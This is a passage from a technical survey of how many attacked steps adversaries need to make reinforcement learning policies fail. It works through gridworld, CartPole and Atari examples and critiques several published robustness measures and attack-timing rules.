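| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entry for cell 1 with one attack left is 100 whether the attacker waits or acts. If the attacker waits, the walker either stays at cell 1 or retreats to cell 0, and one attack is still not enough. If the attacker acts, the walker reaches cell 2, but no attack is left to push it over.

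The table is the same for all three policies, so they have the same damage curve and k* of 3. The best attack targets three steps in a row, during which the policy has no influence.

The policies differ when there are pauses between attacks. In the next table, the attacker attacks every other step:

| Step | Attacked? | Stands still | Retreats one cell | Retreats two cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
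| 1 | Yes | Cell 1 | Cell 1 | Cell 1 |
| 2 | No | Cell 1 | Cell 0 | Cell 0 |
| 3 | Yes | Cell 2 | Cell 1 | Cell 1 |
| 4 | No | Cell 2 | Cell 0 | Cell 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Falls | Cell 1 | Cell 1 |

The walker that stands still falls at the third attacked step. The other two repeat the same short movement for as long as the pattern continues and never fall.

Even this test does not distinguish the two retreating policies, but a single pause after the second attacked step does. The attacker then needs three attacked steps in total against the policy that stands still, four against the one that retreats one cell, and five against the one that retreats two.

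The difference would matter much more if the disturbances came from wind instead of an attacker. Suppose a gust pushes the walker one cell towards the cliff with a probability of 1 per cent at each of 500 steps. The walker that stands still falls if three gusts occur at any time, which happens in about 88 per cent of episodes. The retreating walkers normally fall only after three gusts in a row, which happens in about 0.05 per cent. A k* of 3 is correct for all of them, but it does not measure recovery.

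The example also shows why finding k* requires an attacker who plans ahead. At cell 0, a single attack followed by undisturbed play does the walker no harm. The myopic attacker that Lee and colleagues tested would therefore have no reason to attack, and someone who relied on it to test the walker could wrongly conclude that the walker is safe.

### When chance plays a part

If the environment or the policy is random, the failure condition has to include a probability. Let F_k(s) be the highest probability of failure that an attacker can achieve from state s with at most k attacked steps. The recursion now averages over the possible next states s′:

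F_k(s) = max{ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · F_k(s′), max over b in B(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, b) · F_{k−1}(s′) }

F is 1 in a failure state and 0 if the episode ends without failure. For a required failure probability p, k* is the smallest k for which F_k(s) is at least p.

Suppose the walker stands still and an attacked step moves it with only 80 per cent probability. The attacker needs three successful pushes and has plenty of time.

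| Attacked steps allowed | Highest probability of a fall |
|---|---|
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 6 | 98% |
| 7 | 99.5% |

For the same policy, k* is 3 if failure must occur in at least half of episodes, 5 for at least 90 per cent and 7 for at least 99 per cent. If failure has to be certain, k* is infinite. k* is a cap on the number of attacked steps, and the average number used can be lower. With a cap of five, the attacker uses about 3.7 on average, because the walker often falls before all five are used.

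Chance also gives an advantage to an attacker who reacts to events. Suppose a car comes to a fork and goes left or right at random. On the left-hand road it crashes if it steers left, and on the right-hand road if it steers right. An attacker who waits to see which road the car takes can cause a crash in every episode with one attacked step, but one who has to choose the false steering command in advance succeeds only half the time. Without chance, the two attackers are equally strong, because the second can calculate beforehand everything the first would observe. k* is defined for the best possible attacker, so it normally assumes one who reacts.

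*Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for random environments that also includes the remaining budget in the state. In its example, two victims moved between three locations on a circle for five steps. A move left or right went in the wrong direction with probability 0.2. Two attackers could give the victims false information about their own locations. Each attacker had a budget of 10 for the whole episode, and each attack used between 1 and 3 of it, depending on the victim.

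Each state in this calculation consists of the victims' true and false locations and both attackers' remaining budgets, for at most 9,801 combinations. The optimal attack left the victims with about 51 per cent of their undisturbed reward, whereas random attacks left them with about 84 per cent. According to the paper's cost notation, one attacker had enough budget to attack both victims at every step, so budget limits restricted only the other attacker. Lu and colleagues also tested budgets that refill at every step, where the state doesn't need to include the budget because attackers cannot save any of it for later.

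The same construction works for a defender with a limited budget. In *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023), a defender can change the outcomes of an attacker's actions, and each state combines the attacker's state and action with the defender's remaining budget.

### A price for each attack

Some researchers penalize the attacker for each attack instead of capping the number of attacks. For example, the reward of Li and colleagues' attacker falls as its attack rate rises. If each attacked step adds a penalty λ, in the same units as the return, the attacker chooses k to minimize W_k + λk. The table shows this total for three values of λ, using the damage curve from earlier, with the lowest total in each column in bold.

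| Attacked steps | Lowest return | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 20 | Total at λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| 1 | 95 | 97 | 115 | 135 |
| 2 | 90 | 94 | 130 | 170 |
| 3 | 0 | **6** | **60** | 120 |

Attacking three steps is optimal when the penalty per attacked step is below 33.3, and attacking none is optimal when it is above 33.3. No penalty makes attacking one or two steps optimal. Attacking one step is better than attacking none only if the penalty is below 5, and attacking three is then far better than attacking one.

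An attacker that incurs a fixed penalty per attack never chooses one or two attacks here, because the values at those points, 95 and 90, lie above the straight line from 100 at zero attacks to 0 at three. That line passes through 66.7 at one attack and 33.3 at two. If each additional attack did less harm than the one before, as in a curve of 100, 40, 10 and 0, every number of attacks would be optimal at some penalty.

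A researcher who varies the penalty per attack and records the number of attacks may therefore get the wrong k*. If failure means a return below 93, the correct value for the first curve is 2, but the penalized attacker goes directly from zero attacks to three.

A penalty for each attack acts more like a limit on the average number of attacks per episode than a limit on the number in each episode. An attacker who attacks three times in one episode out of three, and not at all in the others, averages one attacked step per episode and lowers the average return to 66.7. Attacking exactly once in every episode lowers it only to 95.

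In *The Faults in Our π\*s*, a survey of security problems in reinforcement learning, Behzadan and Munir (2018) described a robustness metric based on such a penalty. They considered most metrics then in use ad hoc, including the smallest perturbation bound at which attacks succeed and the number of steps needed to reach an attacker's goal. They noted that researchers studying the security of reinforcement learning had not yet adopted the penalty-based metric.

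The metric comes from Ogunmolu, Gans and Summers (2017), in *Minimax Iterative Dynamic Game*, a paper on robot control. They keep the policy fixed and add an adversary who applies a disturbance v_t at each step. The adversary maximises the expected sum of

c(x_t, u_t) − γ · g(v_t)

where x_t is the state, u_t is the policy's action, c is the ordinary cost of the task, g measures the size of the disturbance and γ is its price. At a very high price, the adversary does best to do nothing. As the price falls, larger disturbances become worthwhile. Ogunmolu and colleagues optimise an adversary for each of a range of prices, plot the resulting cost and look for the critical price, γ*, at which performance becomes unacceptable.

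Both papers define robustness as the inverse of the *smallest* γ at which the adversary causes unacceptable harm, but "smallest" is probably a slip for "largest". Lowering γ only makes the adversary stronger, so if it can cause unacceptable harm at one γ, it can also do so at every lower γ. The largest such γ is therefore the informative one. In the example above, with failure defined as a return below 50, it is about 33.3. This reading also fits the original paper's remark that a large γ* means poor robustness, since the policy then fails even when disturbances are heavily penalized.

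Another difference is that k* counts attacked steps, while this metric penalises the size of the disturbance, so one large disturbance may incur the same penalty as many small ones. Replacing g with a fixed penalty for any disturbance would make γ the penalty per attacked step, but some numbers of attacks could still never be optimal. Ogunmolu and colleagues add that their optimisation method may find an adversary that is only locally optimal. The result is therefore an upper bound on the policy's robustness, just as an imperfect attacker gives an upper bound on k*.

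### A limited number of deviations in robust control

The idea of limiting the number of disturbances is older than attacks on neural network policies. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, applied it to planning with a nominal model, whose transition probabilities and rewards are estimated from data and may be wrong. Earlier robust planning methods assumed that every parameter could take its worst possible value at the same time, which leads to very cautious plans. Mannor and colleagues instead allowed at most D deviations from the nominal model. With D = 0, the planner treats the nominal model as exact. With D equal to the number of steps, the model may be wrong at every step, as in the earlier methods.

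They imagine an opponent, Nature, who chooses the deviations to minimize the return. In their *non-adaptive* version, Nature chooses in advance up to D states whose parameters deviate. A changed state stays changed however often the planner returns to it, so D counts states, not steps. In the *adaptive* version, which corresponds to k*, Nature reacts to events, and D limits the number of steps at which the parameters deviate.

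The two versions differ greatly in difficulty. Mannor and colleagues prove that the non-adaptive problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with its size. This holds even if each state's possible parameters form a line segment. If only the rewards can deviate, the problem can be solved in polynomial time under mild conditions. The hardness result is about finding a good policy against the worst deviations, so it does not by itself settle how hard it is to find the worst deviations for a fixed policy.

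For the adaptive problem, they prove that backward induction finds the optimal plan if the state includes the number of deviations left. The running time is proportional to

T · D · |S| · |A| · (|S| + M)

where T is the number of steps, |S| the number of states, |A| the number of actions and M the work needed to find the worst deviation in one state. The time grows in proportion to D instead of exponentially. They extend the method to endless episodes with discounted rewards and to fractional deviations, where a small deviation uses up only part of one unit of the budget.

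At each step, the planner in this algorithm chooses the action with the best worst-case result. If a fixed policy π chooses the action instead, the calculation gives W_k. A forced-action attack is one kind of deviation, since replacing action a with b has the same effect as giving a the transition probabilities and reward of b. Mannor and colleagues require each set of possible parameters to be convex, meaning that it includes all mixtures of its members. This doesn't change the result, because the attacker gains nothing by mixing actions instead of forcing the worst one.

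They also connect the limit D with random faults. If the parameters deviate independently at each step and the expected number of deviations is m, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the total number is at most

m + ⅓ ln(1/δ) · (1 + √(1 + 18m / ln(1/δ)))

For 500 steps with a 2 per cent chance of a deviation at each, m is 10. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 18.8, so at least 95 per cent of episodes have at most 18 deviations. A policy whose k* is 19 or higher for deviations of this kind will therefore survive at least 95 per cent of such episodes. The formula is somewhat cautious, since the exact binomial calculation gives a limit of 15 deviations instead of 18.

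Mannor and colleagues tested the adaptive method on a simulated shop with room for 20 items. On most days a random number of customers arrived, ten on average, but on some days there was a rush of 20. The shop lost money on unsold stock and paid penalties for orders it could not fill. The researchers made each 100-day plan for a set maximum number of rushes. Over 100,000 simulated runs, plans made for roughly the expected number of rushes did about as well as the plan that is optimal when the probability of a rush is known. Plans made for no rushes, or for a rush every day, did worse.

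### The highest count any policy could reach

A k* of 3 may reflect a weakness of the policy, or it may be the best that any policy can achieve in the task. Research on automatic controller design offers a way to tell which. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) models the task as a game on a graph between a controller and its environment. When the controller chooses a move, a disturbance may take the game to a different position. The *resilience* of a position is the number of disturbances needed to make even the best controller lose from there.

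In their terminology, a k-resilient controller wins despite k − 1 disturbances. The resilience of the starting position, when finite, is therefore the highest k* any controller could have. For the walker at cell 0, it is 3, because three attacked steps in a row defeat every policy. All three policies in the example reach this maximum, so further training could not raise their k*, but it could still improve their recovery between attacks.

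Neider and colleagues credit Dallal, Neider and Tabuada with solving the problem for safety games, in which the controller must avoid a set of unsafe positions. Neider and colleagues give an algorithm for a much wider range of goals. It repeatedly solves the game without disturbances, and the number of repetitions grows linearly with the size of the graph. In endless games, some positions have no finite count, because the best controller starting there can withstand any finite number of disturbances. From some of these positions it loses if the disturbances never stop, and from others it still wins.

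These results apply to finite graphs, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (2020) therefore divides the continuous states and control inputs into a grid, finds an optimally resilient controller for the grid and transfers it to the original system. As the grid becomes finer, the transferred controller approaches an optimally resilient controller for the original system, if one exists. The paper proves that one always exists for the grid, but it was still unknown whether one always exists for the continuous system.

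## Estimating the minimum with a trained adversary in CartPole

An exact search for the best attack soon becomes too large, so some researchers train an adversary and count how many steps it attacks. The adversary is a reinforcement learning policy that plays many episodes against the fixed victim policy, receiving a reward for the harm it causes and a penalty for each attack. Behzadan and Hsu presented a procedure of this kind at a 2019 workshop and tried it on three CartPole policies.

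### Two measures based on regret

Both of their measures use adversarial regret, the return lost to the attack:

- "Test-time resilience" is the smallest number of attacked steps that causes the largest possible regret.
- "Test-time robustness" is the largest regret that an attacker can cause with at most δ_max attacked steps.

Resilience is the number of attacked steps at which the damage curve first reaches its lowest point, and robustness is how far the curve has dropped at δ_max. For the example curve of 100, 95, 90 and 0, the resilience is 3, and the robustness for δ_max = 2 is 10. The name "robustness" is misleading, because a higher value means a greater loss and therefore a weaker policy.

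### How the adversary learns

At each step, the adversary receives the current state and the action the victim is about to take, then either does nothing or makes a forced-action attack. When every attack carries the same penalty, Behzadan and Hsu let the adversary force only the action with the lowest Q-value. CartPole has only two actions, pushing the cart left or right, so an attack normally reverses the victim's push.

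A DQN victim supplies its own Q-values. The other two victims, trained with A2C and with PPO2 (an implementation of PPO), estimate only state values, so Behzadan and Hsu compute

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′)

where s′ is the state that follows action a. This can waste attacks, because A2C and PPO2 policies do not choose actions by comparing these values. The action with the lower estimate may be the one that the policy has already chosen. The algorithm, as printed, would then force that same action and charge the adversary for an attack that changes nothing. Wasted attacks would raise the counts for A2C and PPO2 but not for DQN.

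To measure resilience, the adversary receives the following rewards:

- 0 for a step it leaves alone
- −c for a step it attacks, with c = 1 in the experiments
- R_max − R at the end of the episode, where R is the victim's return and R_max is the highest possible return, here 500

To measure robustness, Behzadan and Hsu keep the final reward but increase the penalty for attacks beyond the cap, δ_max. The penalty is c for each of the first δ_max attacks and c × δ_max for each later one.

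The test then has four stages:

1. If the victim's Q-values are not available, the tester trains a copy that imitates the victim and uses the copy's values.
2. The tester trains the adversary until the regret and the number of attacks stop changing. In the CartPole experiments, the adversary was a DQN policy with at most 100,000 training steps.
3. The trained adversary plays further episodes against the victim. The tester records the cost of its attacks to measure resilience, or the regret to measure robustness.
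4. The tester reports the average. With c = 1, the average cost is the average number of attacked steps.

### Results for three policies

The table gives the resilience results. The last column is the average number of steps before the episode ended, which equals 500 minus the regret.

| Victim policy | Attacked steps at the end of training | Attacked steps at test time | Regret at test time | Steps survived at test time |
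|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.13 | 6.95 | 491.15 | 8.85 |
| PPO2 | 7.49 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 9.53 |
| A2C | 7.69 | 8.71 | 488.16 | 11.84 |

Behzadan and Hsu conclude that the A2C policy is the most resilient and the DQN policy the least.

Behzadan and Hsu report robustness results only from training. With a cap of ten attacked steps, the adversaries used about as many attacks as they had without a cap, which makes sense because seven or eight were enough. With a cap of five, the regret was 462.5 for DQN, 268.2 for PPO2 and 224 for A2C. Behzadan and Hsu interpret these values as giving the same ranking, with DQN again the weakest.

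### Why the adversary used about seven attacks

The resilience results look like estimates of k*, but they do not show the fewest attacks that make the pole fall. If the adversary attacks k steps and the episode ends after L steps, its total reward is

500 − L − k

The adversary therefore minimises k + L, the number of attacks plus the survival time. It earns a reward of 484 if it makes the pole fall at step 9 with seven attacks, but only 197 if it makes the pole fall at step 300 with three, even though the second result would prove that k* is at most 3.

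The adversary's discount factor of 0.99 also encourages it to cause an early fall. The final reward comes at the end of the episode, so each extra step reduces its discounted value. Delaying the fall from step 9 to step 10 lowers the adversary's return by more than the penalty for five attacks.

The standard CartPole equations show how this changes the count. Suppose the pole starts upright and still, and the policy always pushes against the attacker. The attacker reverses the first few pushes in a row, then leaves the policy to correct the lean as well as it can. The outcomes are:

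| Pushes reversed | Outcome | k + L | Adversary's discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The pole leans about 9 degrees and recovers | 505 | −5 |
| 6 | The pole falls at step 11 | 17 | 436 |
| 7 | The pole falls at step 10 | 17 | 441 |
| 8 | The pole falls at step 9 | 17 | 445 |

Six attacks are enough to make the pole fall, but the adversary receives the most reward with eight. Without discounting, using six would not bring more reward than using eight, because each attack it omits delays the fall by one step.

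The attacker can use the policy's first push to make the pole fall with one fewer attack. When the pole starts upright, neither direction is better for the first push, so the attacker can wait for it and then force the next pushes in the same direction. The pole then falls at step 11 after five attacks, or at step 9 after seven. If failure means that the pole falls, no policy can have a forced-action k* above five from this start, and a particular policy may fail after fewer well-timed attacks.

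The test-time counts of 6.95 to 8.71 are all above this limit. They fit much better with the fastest possible fall from an upright start, which takes seven or eight attacks over nine steps. From the simulator's most favourable starting positions, the pole can fall at step 8, which explains the maximum regret of 492 that Behzadan and Hsu report for all three policies.

The adversaries attacked between 74 and 81 per cent of the steps the victims survived. A competent policy tries to correct the lean at almost every step, so an attacker who wants the fastest fall has to reverse almost every push. Any competent CartPole policy would therefore get a similar count, while one that sometimes pushed the wrong way by itself would get a lower count.

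### What happened with a cap of five

The results for five attacks are further evidence that the resilience test overstates k*. The regret of 462.5 against DQN means that the average episode lasted 37.5 steps. An episode's regret cannot exceed 492, so at least 94 per cent of the episodes must have ended early. About five attacks were therefore enough to make this policy fail in nearly every episode, though somewhat later than with seven.

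By the same calculation, at least 55 per cent of PPO2 episodes and 46 per cent of A2C episodes ended early. These regrets are surprisingly low. If the pole starts upright and still, five forced actions can make any policy fail by step 11, for a regret of 489. The starting positions vary a little, but an attacker can also wait until the policy has brought the pole close to upright. The regrets of 268.2 and 224 probably reflect how well the adversaries learned more than how robust PPO2 and A2C are. For A2C, Behzadan and Hsu describe the figure only as "the best 5-action indication of convergence".

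The reward algorithm may have contributed to this. As printed, it gives a larger penalty for attacks beyond the cap but still carries them out. With a cap of five, the penalty is 1 for each of the first five attacks and 5 for each later one. Five attacks on PPO2 with a regret of 268.2 give the adversary a reward of 263.2 before discounting. Eight attacks with a regret of 490 have a total penalty of 20 and give a reward of 470, so the adversary would gain by exceeding the cap. A strict test would have to block attacks beyond the cap.

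The adversary's input also omits the number of attacks it has left, although its reward depends on that number. It cannot distinguish situations that differ only in the remaining budget, so it cannot plan to save an attack for later. In CartPole, it can partly infer how many attacks have already succeeded from the speed of the falling pole. Other tasks may not allow this inference, and in those tasks the adversary needs the remaining budget as an input, as in the exact calculation of the damage curve.

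### Why most attacks came early

Over 100 episodes per victim, most attacks fell on the first steps, as expected from an adversary that gains from every step it cuts from the episode. The episodes also lasted only about nine to twelve steps on average, so there were hardly any late steps to attack, and even the first steps were close to the end state.

Behzadan and Hsu were mistaken to see a contradiction, because Lin and colleagues do not claim that attacks work best near the end state. In Pong, Lin and colleagues' preference rule selects the moments when the ball is about to reach the paddle, which occur in every rally throughout the match. The misreading may have come from their example, in which the attacked step comes shortly before the policy loses a point.

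The two approaches could still choose different steps in CartPole. While the pole is upright, pushing left or right is about equally good, so a rule based on the policy's preference would probably not attack until the pole leans. A fair comparison would need the same victim, failure condition and number of attacks.

### Two errors with opposite signs

Even with a better reward, the count from a trained adversary would differ from the number of attacked steps a real attacker needs. One source of error would make the count too high, and another would make it too low.

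The first is imperfect training. An adversary that has not found the best attack uses more steps than necessary, so its count is too high. Behzadan and Hsu acknowledge that their procedure may not find the best adversary. The count can also be too high when training appears to have settled, because the adversary may never have tried a better sequence of attacks. Zheng, Ma and Wang (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness Of Reinforcement Learning With Adversarial Policy*, say that some methods for training adversaries need a large amount of experience because they explore poorly.

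CartPole shows why exploration matters. Five reversed pushes in a row may only reduce the adversary's reward by 5, while a sixth brings a reward of more than 400. An adversary that attacks at random with probability one half will reverse the first six pushes about once in 64 episodes, so it soon discovers the large reward. If a task required 20 particular attacks in a row, random attacks would produce that sequence about once in a million attempts.

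The second error comes from assuming that the attacker can force any action, which can make the count underestimate how many steps an observation attacker needs to attack.

Suppose the best forced-action attacker needs five steps and the trained adversary uses seven. The adversary's count would be too high for an observation attacker that needs six steps, and too low for one that needs forty or never succeeds. Behzadan and Hsu call their result a "loose lower bound" on resilience, but this holds only if the adversary is close enough to the best one. Otherwise, its count can exceed the true minimum even for observation attacks.

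Pong results in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) illustrate both errors, although they measure return instead of attacked steps. The smallest perturbation bound tested was ε = 1/255, one level on the screen's brightness scale. At this bound, PGD, an iterative gradient-based attack, reduced the return of an ordinary DQN policy from 21 to −21, the lowest possible score. PA-AD, which trains an adversary, only reduced it to −18.2. The best attacker within this bound does at least as well as PGD, so the trained adversary must have fallen short of the strongest possible attack.

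PA-AD was stronger, however, against SA-DQN, a policy trained to resist perturbations. At ε = 3/255, PGD left its return at 21, while PA-AD lowered it to 18.7. Neither attack is always stronger, so a tester should run several and keep the lowest number of attacked steps that causes the failure condition.

The same experiments show how much a forced-action attack can differ from an observation attack. Three policies trained for robustness kept a perfect return of 21 at ε = 1/255 under all three observation attacks in the comparison. An attacker who could force actions would still make each policy lose points by moving the paddle away from the ball. The number of forced actions needed to lose a point is therefore finite, while the number of attacked observations needed at this ε may be infinite. The results do not prove that it is infinite, because a stronger observation attack might succeed.

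A tester can reduce each error separately. To address imperfect training, the tester can train several adversaries from different random starts and check them against an exhaustive search for small numbers of attacks. To address the assumption that an attack can force an action, the tester can replace each forced action with an actual perturbation of the observation and record how often the policy takes the intended action.

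A low average count can also indicate a weak adversary. An adversary that makes no attacks in half of the episodes and eight in each of the others averages four, although it never causes failure with fewer than eight. The average is meaningful only together with the share of episodes in which the victim fails.

### How much the comparison can support

Behzadan and Hsu report results for one environment and one policy per training method. At test time, DQN and PPO2 differ by 0.77 attacked steps, and DQN and A2C by 1.76. More test episodes would make each average more precise, but they would not show whether another DQN policy, trained from a different random start, would need the same number of attacked steps to fail.

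Another problem is that the A2C count of 8.71 attacks overstates the minimum. At the end of its training, the adversary used fewer attacks (7.69) and caused more regret (491.44 instead of 488.16) than at test time, so a better attack on this policy existed. In the training figures, A2C and PPO2 are only 0.2 attacked steps apart.

The three victims also trained for very different numbers of steps, with DQN at 100,000, A2C at 500,000 and PPO2 at a million. Even a large and reliable difference in their attacked-step counts could therefore reflect the amount of training instead of the method. More training does not explain the whole order, since A2C ranks above PPO2 with half as much, but the experiment cannot separate the two influences.

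The choice of R_max is a smaller issue. Regret is defined relative to the victim's own score without an attack, but the algorithms calculate it relative to a perfect score of 500. If a policy averaged 480 without an attack, 20 points of its apparent regret would come from its own mistakes. This makes little difference when the pole falls within ten steps, but it could matter for attacks that do less damage.

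The adversary took longer to train against DQN than against the other two policies, even though DQN needed the fewest attacked steps to fail. A low count therefore does not mean that an effective attack is easy to learn. An attacker with little time to train might find the DQN policy the hardest of the three to defeat.

### Later uses of the measures

No independent replication of the CartPole experiment appears to have been published. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* repeats both definitions but calculates resilience as the victim's average return under attack. DQN's resilience would then be 8.85, the number of steps it survived, rather than Behzadan and Hsu's 6.95, the number of attacks.

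Newer work also uses the terms differently. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) studies policies that recommend how to relieve overloaded lines in an electricity grid. One of its robustness measures is adversarial regret under another name, but it uses "resilience" to mean recovery, which it measures by the size and duration of the loss in reward. A policy that fails after three attacks but recovers quickly from two could do well on this resilience measure and badly on Behzadan and Hsu's.

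One of the attackers that Tjhay and colleagues describe is also a trained adversary, but it can only change the policy's input. At each step it can do nothing, replace up to three measurements with zero or a very large number, or alter measurements by at most 10 per cent to steer the policy towards a chosen action. The policy may ignore the false data, so this design avoids the forced-action assumption. The adversary learns to cause the largest loss of reward, with no fixed penalty for each attack, so the number of steps it attacks is not an estimate of k*.

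Tjhay and colleagues use other measures instead, including the number of steps at which the recommended action changes and the number of steps before the grid fails. They also divide the total reward by the number of actions taken, because false data can lead the policy to intervene unnecessarily, and interventions in a power grid cost money.

In *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire and Nguyen (2023) train policies to keep an approximation of regret low. They argue that the usual alternative, maximising the worst-case return, can make a policy extremely cautious.

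## Choosing steps from the policy's own outputs

A trained adversary needs many practice episodes before it chooses good steps to attack. The attacker can avoid this training by using numbers that the victim policy already computes, such as its action probabilities, as a sign of whether a step matters. It scores each step as it comes and attacks if the score passes a threshold, so it only has to choose the threshold rather than search all 2ᴸ subsets of an episode's L steps. According to Schott and colleagues, one such rule needs a single pass through the network per step, whereas Sun and co-authors first have to train a model that finds the critical moments.

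### High estimated value

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tried a rule of this kind on a Pong policy trained with A3C. An A3C network outputs action probabilities and an estimate of the state value, V(s). Kos and Song perturbed the image only when V(s), computed from the unaltered image, was above 1.4. They wanted to disrupt the policy when it was close to earning a reward. They generated the perturbations using FGSM with ε = 0.001.

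A comparison attack targeted every tenth frame regardless of the value. It used 125 injections per episode on average and did little harm. The value rule used 120 and was very effective, so the choice of steps made a large difference with almost the same number of injections.

In another test, they computed a new perturbation only at every tenth frame but kept adding it to the nine frames in between. This did as much harm as computing a new perturbation for each frame. It saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of attacked steps. The policy still receives an altered image at every step, so the attack rate is still 100 per cent. The result suggests that a perturbation made for one image also works on the next few, probably because consecutive Pong images are similar.

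The reason the value rule did so well is less clear. Values usually change gradually during a rally, so the frames above the threshold probably come in runs, while the blind attacks are always ten frames apart. A run of wrong moves can take the paddle too far from the ball to get back in time, but after each blind attack the policy has nine frames to correct the error. Some of the rule's advantage may therefore come from attacking consecutive frames rather than high-value ones. A test with 120 injections in randomly placed runs could separate the two effects.

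There is also reason to doubt that high values mark important steps in other tasks, because V(s) estimates how much return lies ahead, not how much of it depends on the next action. In Pong, the value is high once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, but no action can then change who wins the point. In CartPole, the value is high in every state from which the policy can keep the pole from falling, except near the end of the episode, so a value threshold would select nearly all of these steps or hardly any.

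### A strong preference for one action

Lin and colleagues compared the actions available at the same step. For an A3C policy, which gives each action a a probability π(a | s), they defined the preference as

c(s) = max_a π(a | s) − min_a π(a | s)

The attacker perturbs the observation if c(s) is at least the threshold β. The idea is that a well-trained policy spreads its probability evenly when the choice of action makes no difference and concentrates it when one action is essential.

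DQN gives Q-values instead of probabilities, so Lin and colleagues first converted them with the softmax function:

p(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b e^(Q(s, b)/T)

c(s) = max_a p(a | s) − min_a p(a | s)

The sum runs over all actions b. The temperature T controls how strongly differences in Q-value affect the probabilities, and Lin and colleagues set it to 1.

At the selected steps, they used Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack, designed for image classifiers, to push the policy towards its least preferred action. They stopped the search once the largest change to any pixel was below 0.007 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

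The experiment covered Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command, with policies trained by A3C and by DQN. For each policy, Lin and colleagues varied β and recorded the return at each attack rate. The lowest rate that reduced the return as much as attacking every step was about 25 per cent on average. DQN policies were more vulnerable than A3C policies in most of the games, though not in Pong.

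The 25 per cent figure shows how much of the attack on every step was unnecessary, but it is not an estimate of k*. In an episode of 1,250 steps, it would be about 312 attacked steps. Attacking far fewer steps might be enough to meet a milder failure condition, such as losing half the normal return.

More recent results with this rule are mixed. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the rule as a baseline for a new attack on Breakout. The table gives average returns over ten runs for two of the paper's four victim policies.

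| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 427 | 356 | 427 |
| FGSM at every step | 34 | 41 | 118 | 130 |
| Preference rule | 58 | 44 | 68 | 69 |

With white-box access, the preference rule did most of the damage that FGSM did, and He and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of locating critical states. With black-box access, where the attacker computes perturbations on a substitute policy, the preference rule did more damage than FGSM. Timing alone is unlikely to explain this, because FGSM also attacks every step that the rule selects. The two attacks probably also compute perturbations differently, as they did in Lin and colleagues' original design. The return alone also doesn't show how many steps the rule attacked.

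### Low entropy

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu and colleagues measured confidence by the entropy of the action probabilities. With m available actions, their score is

ζ(s) = − Σ_a p(a | s) · log p(a | s) / log m

ζ(s) is 1 if all actions are equally probable and close to 0 if one action has nearly all the probability. The attacker strikes when ζ(s) is below a threshold.

Entropy depends on all the probabilities, while preference depends only on the highest and lowest. The table compares the two scores for invented states with six actions.

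| State | Action probabilities | Preference c | Entropy ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one clear choice | 0.95, and five of 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| B: two equal favourites | 0.5, 0.5, and four of 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| C: one favourite | 0.6, and five of 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| D: only one action ruled out | five of 0.2, and 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| E: no preference | six of 1/6 | 0 | 1 |

Both rules select state A first, but they order B and C differently. The preference rule puts C slightly ahead, while the entropy rule puts B clearly ahead.

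Qu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can query the policy but can't see its weights. They used a genetic algorithm to search for the position and brightness of a few pixels that would change the policy's action. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far.

In the most restricted test on Breakout, the attacker changed one pixel in each attacked frame. Attacking an average of six frames reduced the DQN policy's average return from 224 to 13.7. Because Breakout returns can't be negative, an average this low means that at least 87 per cent of the episodes ended with less than half the normal return. A player has five lives, so six attacks are slightly more than one per life.

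However, the single pixel could change from black to white, which is a tiny perturbation in the ℓ0 norm but the largest possible one in the ℓ∞ norm. The six attacked frames are therefore not comparable with a count measured under Lin and colleagues' limit of 0.007.

With the same settings, the attacker struck the PPO2 policy at 27 frames and also reduced its return considerably. The threshold determined how many frames the attacker struck, and some of the 27 attacks may have been unnecessary, so the count doesn't show that PPO2 needed more attacks than DQN. Qu and colleagues observed that far fewer DQN frames qualify at a given threshold, which they attribute to the conversion from Q-values to probabilities.

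The conversion also makes the result depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose one of six actions has a Q-value of 1 and the others have 0. At T = 1, the preference is 0.22. If the game awarded ten times as many points, the Q-values would be 10 and 0, and the preference would be almost 1. A threshold of 0.5 would select the step only in the second case, even though the relative values of the actions are the same in both.

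### Attacks that shorten the episode

Qu and colleagues calculated an attack rate of about 1 per cent for DQN by dividing the six attacked frames by 535, which they describe as the average total number of frames. They don't specify whether that average comes from attacked or undisturbed episodes. If undisturbed episodes lasted 535 frames but attacked ones only 150, the rate in attacked episodes would be 4 per cent.

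In all six of their games, the total number of frames fell as the number of attacked frames rose. The effect was especially clear in Breakout, where the player loses a life with each missed ball and fewer than 50 attacked frames shortened the episode considerably. As in CartPole, a shorter episode raises the attack rate. This can also distort Lin and colleagues' curves, because their attack rate is the share of steps attacked within each episode. Dividing the number of attacked steps by the length of an undisturbed episode from the same start would avoid the distortion.

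### Does confidence show which steps matter?

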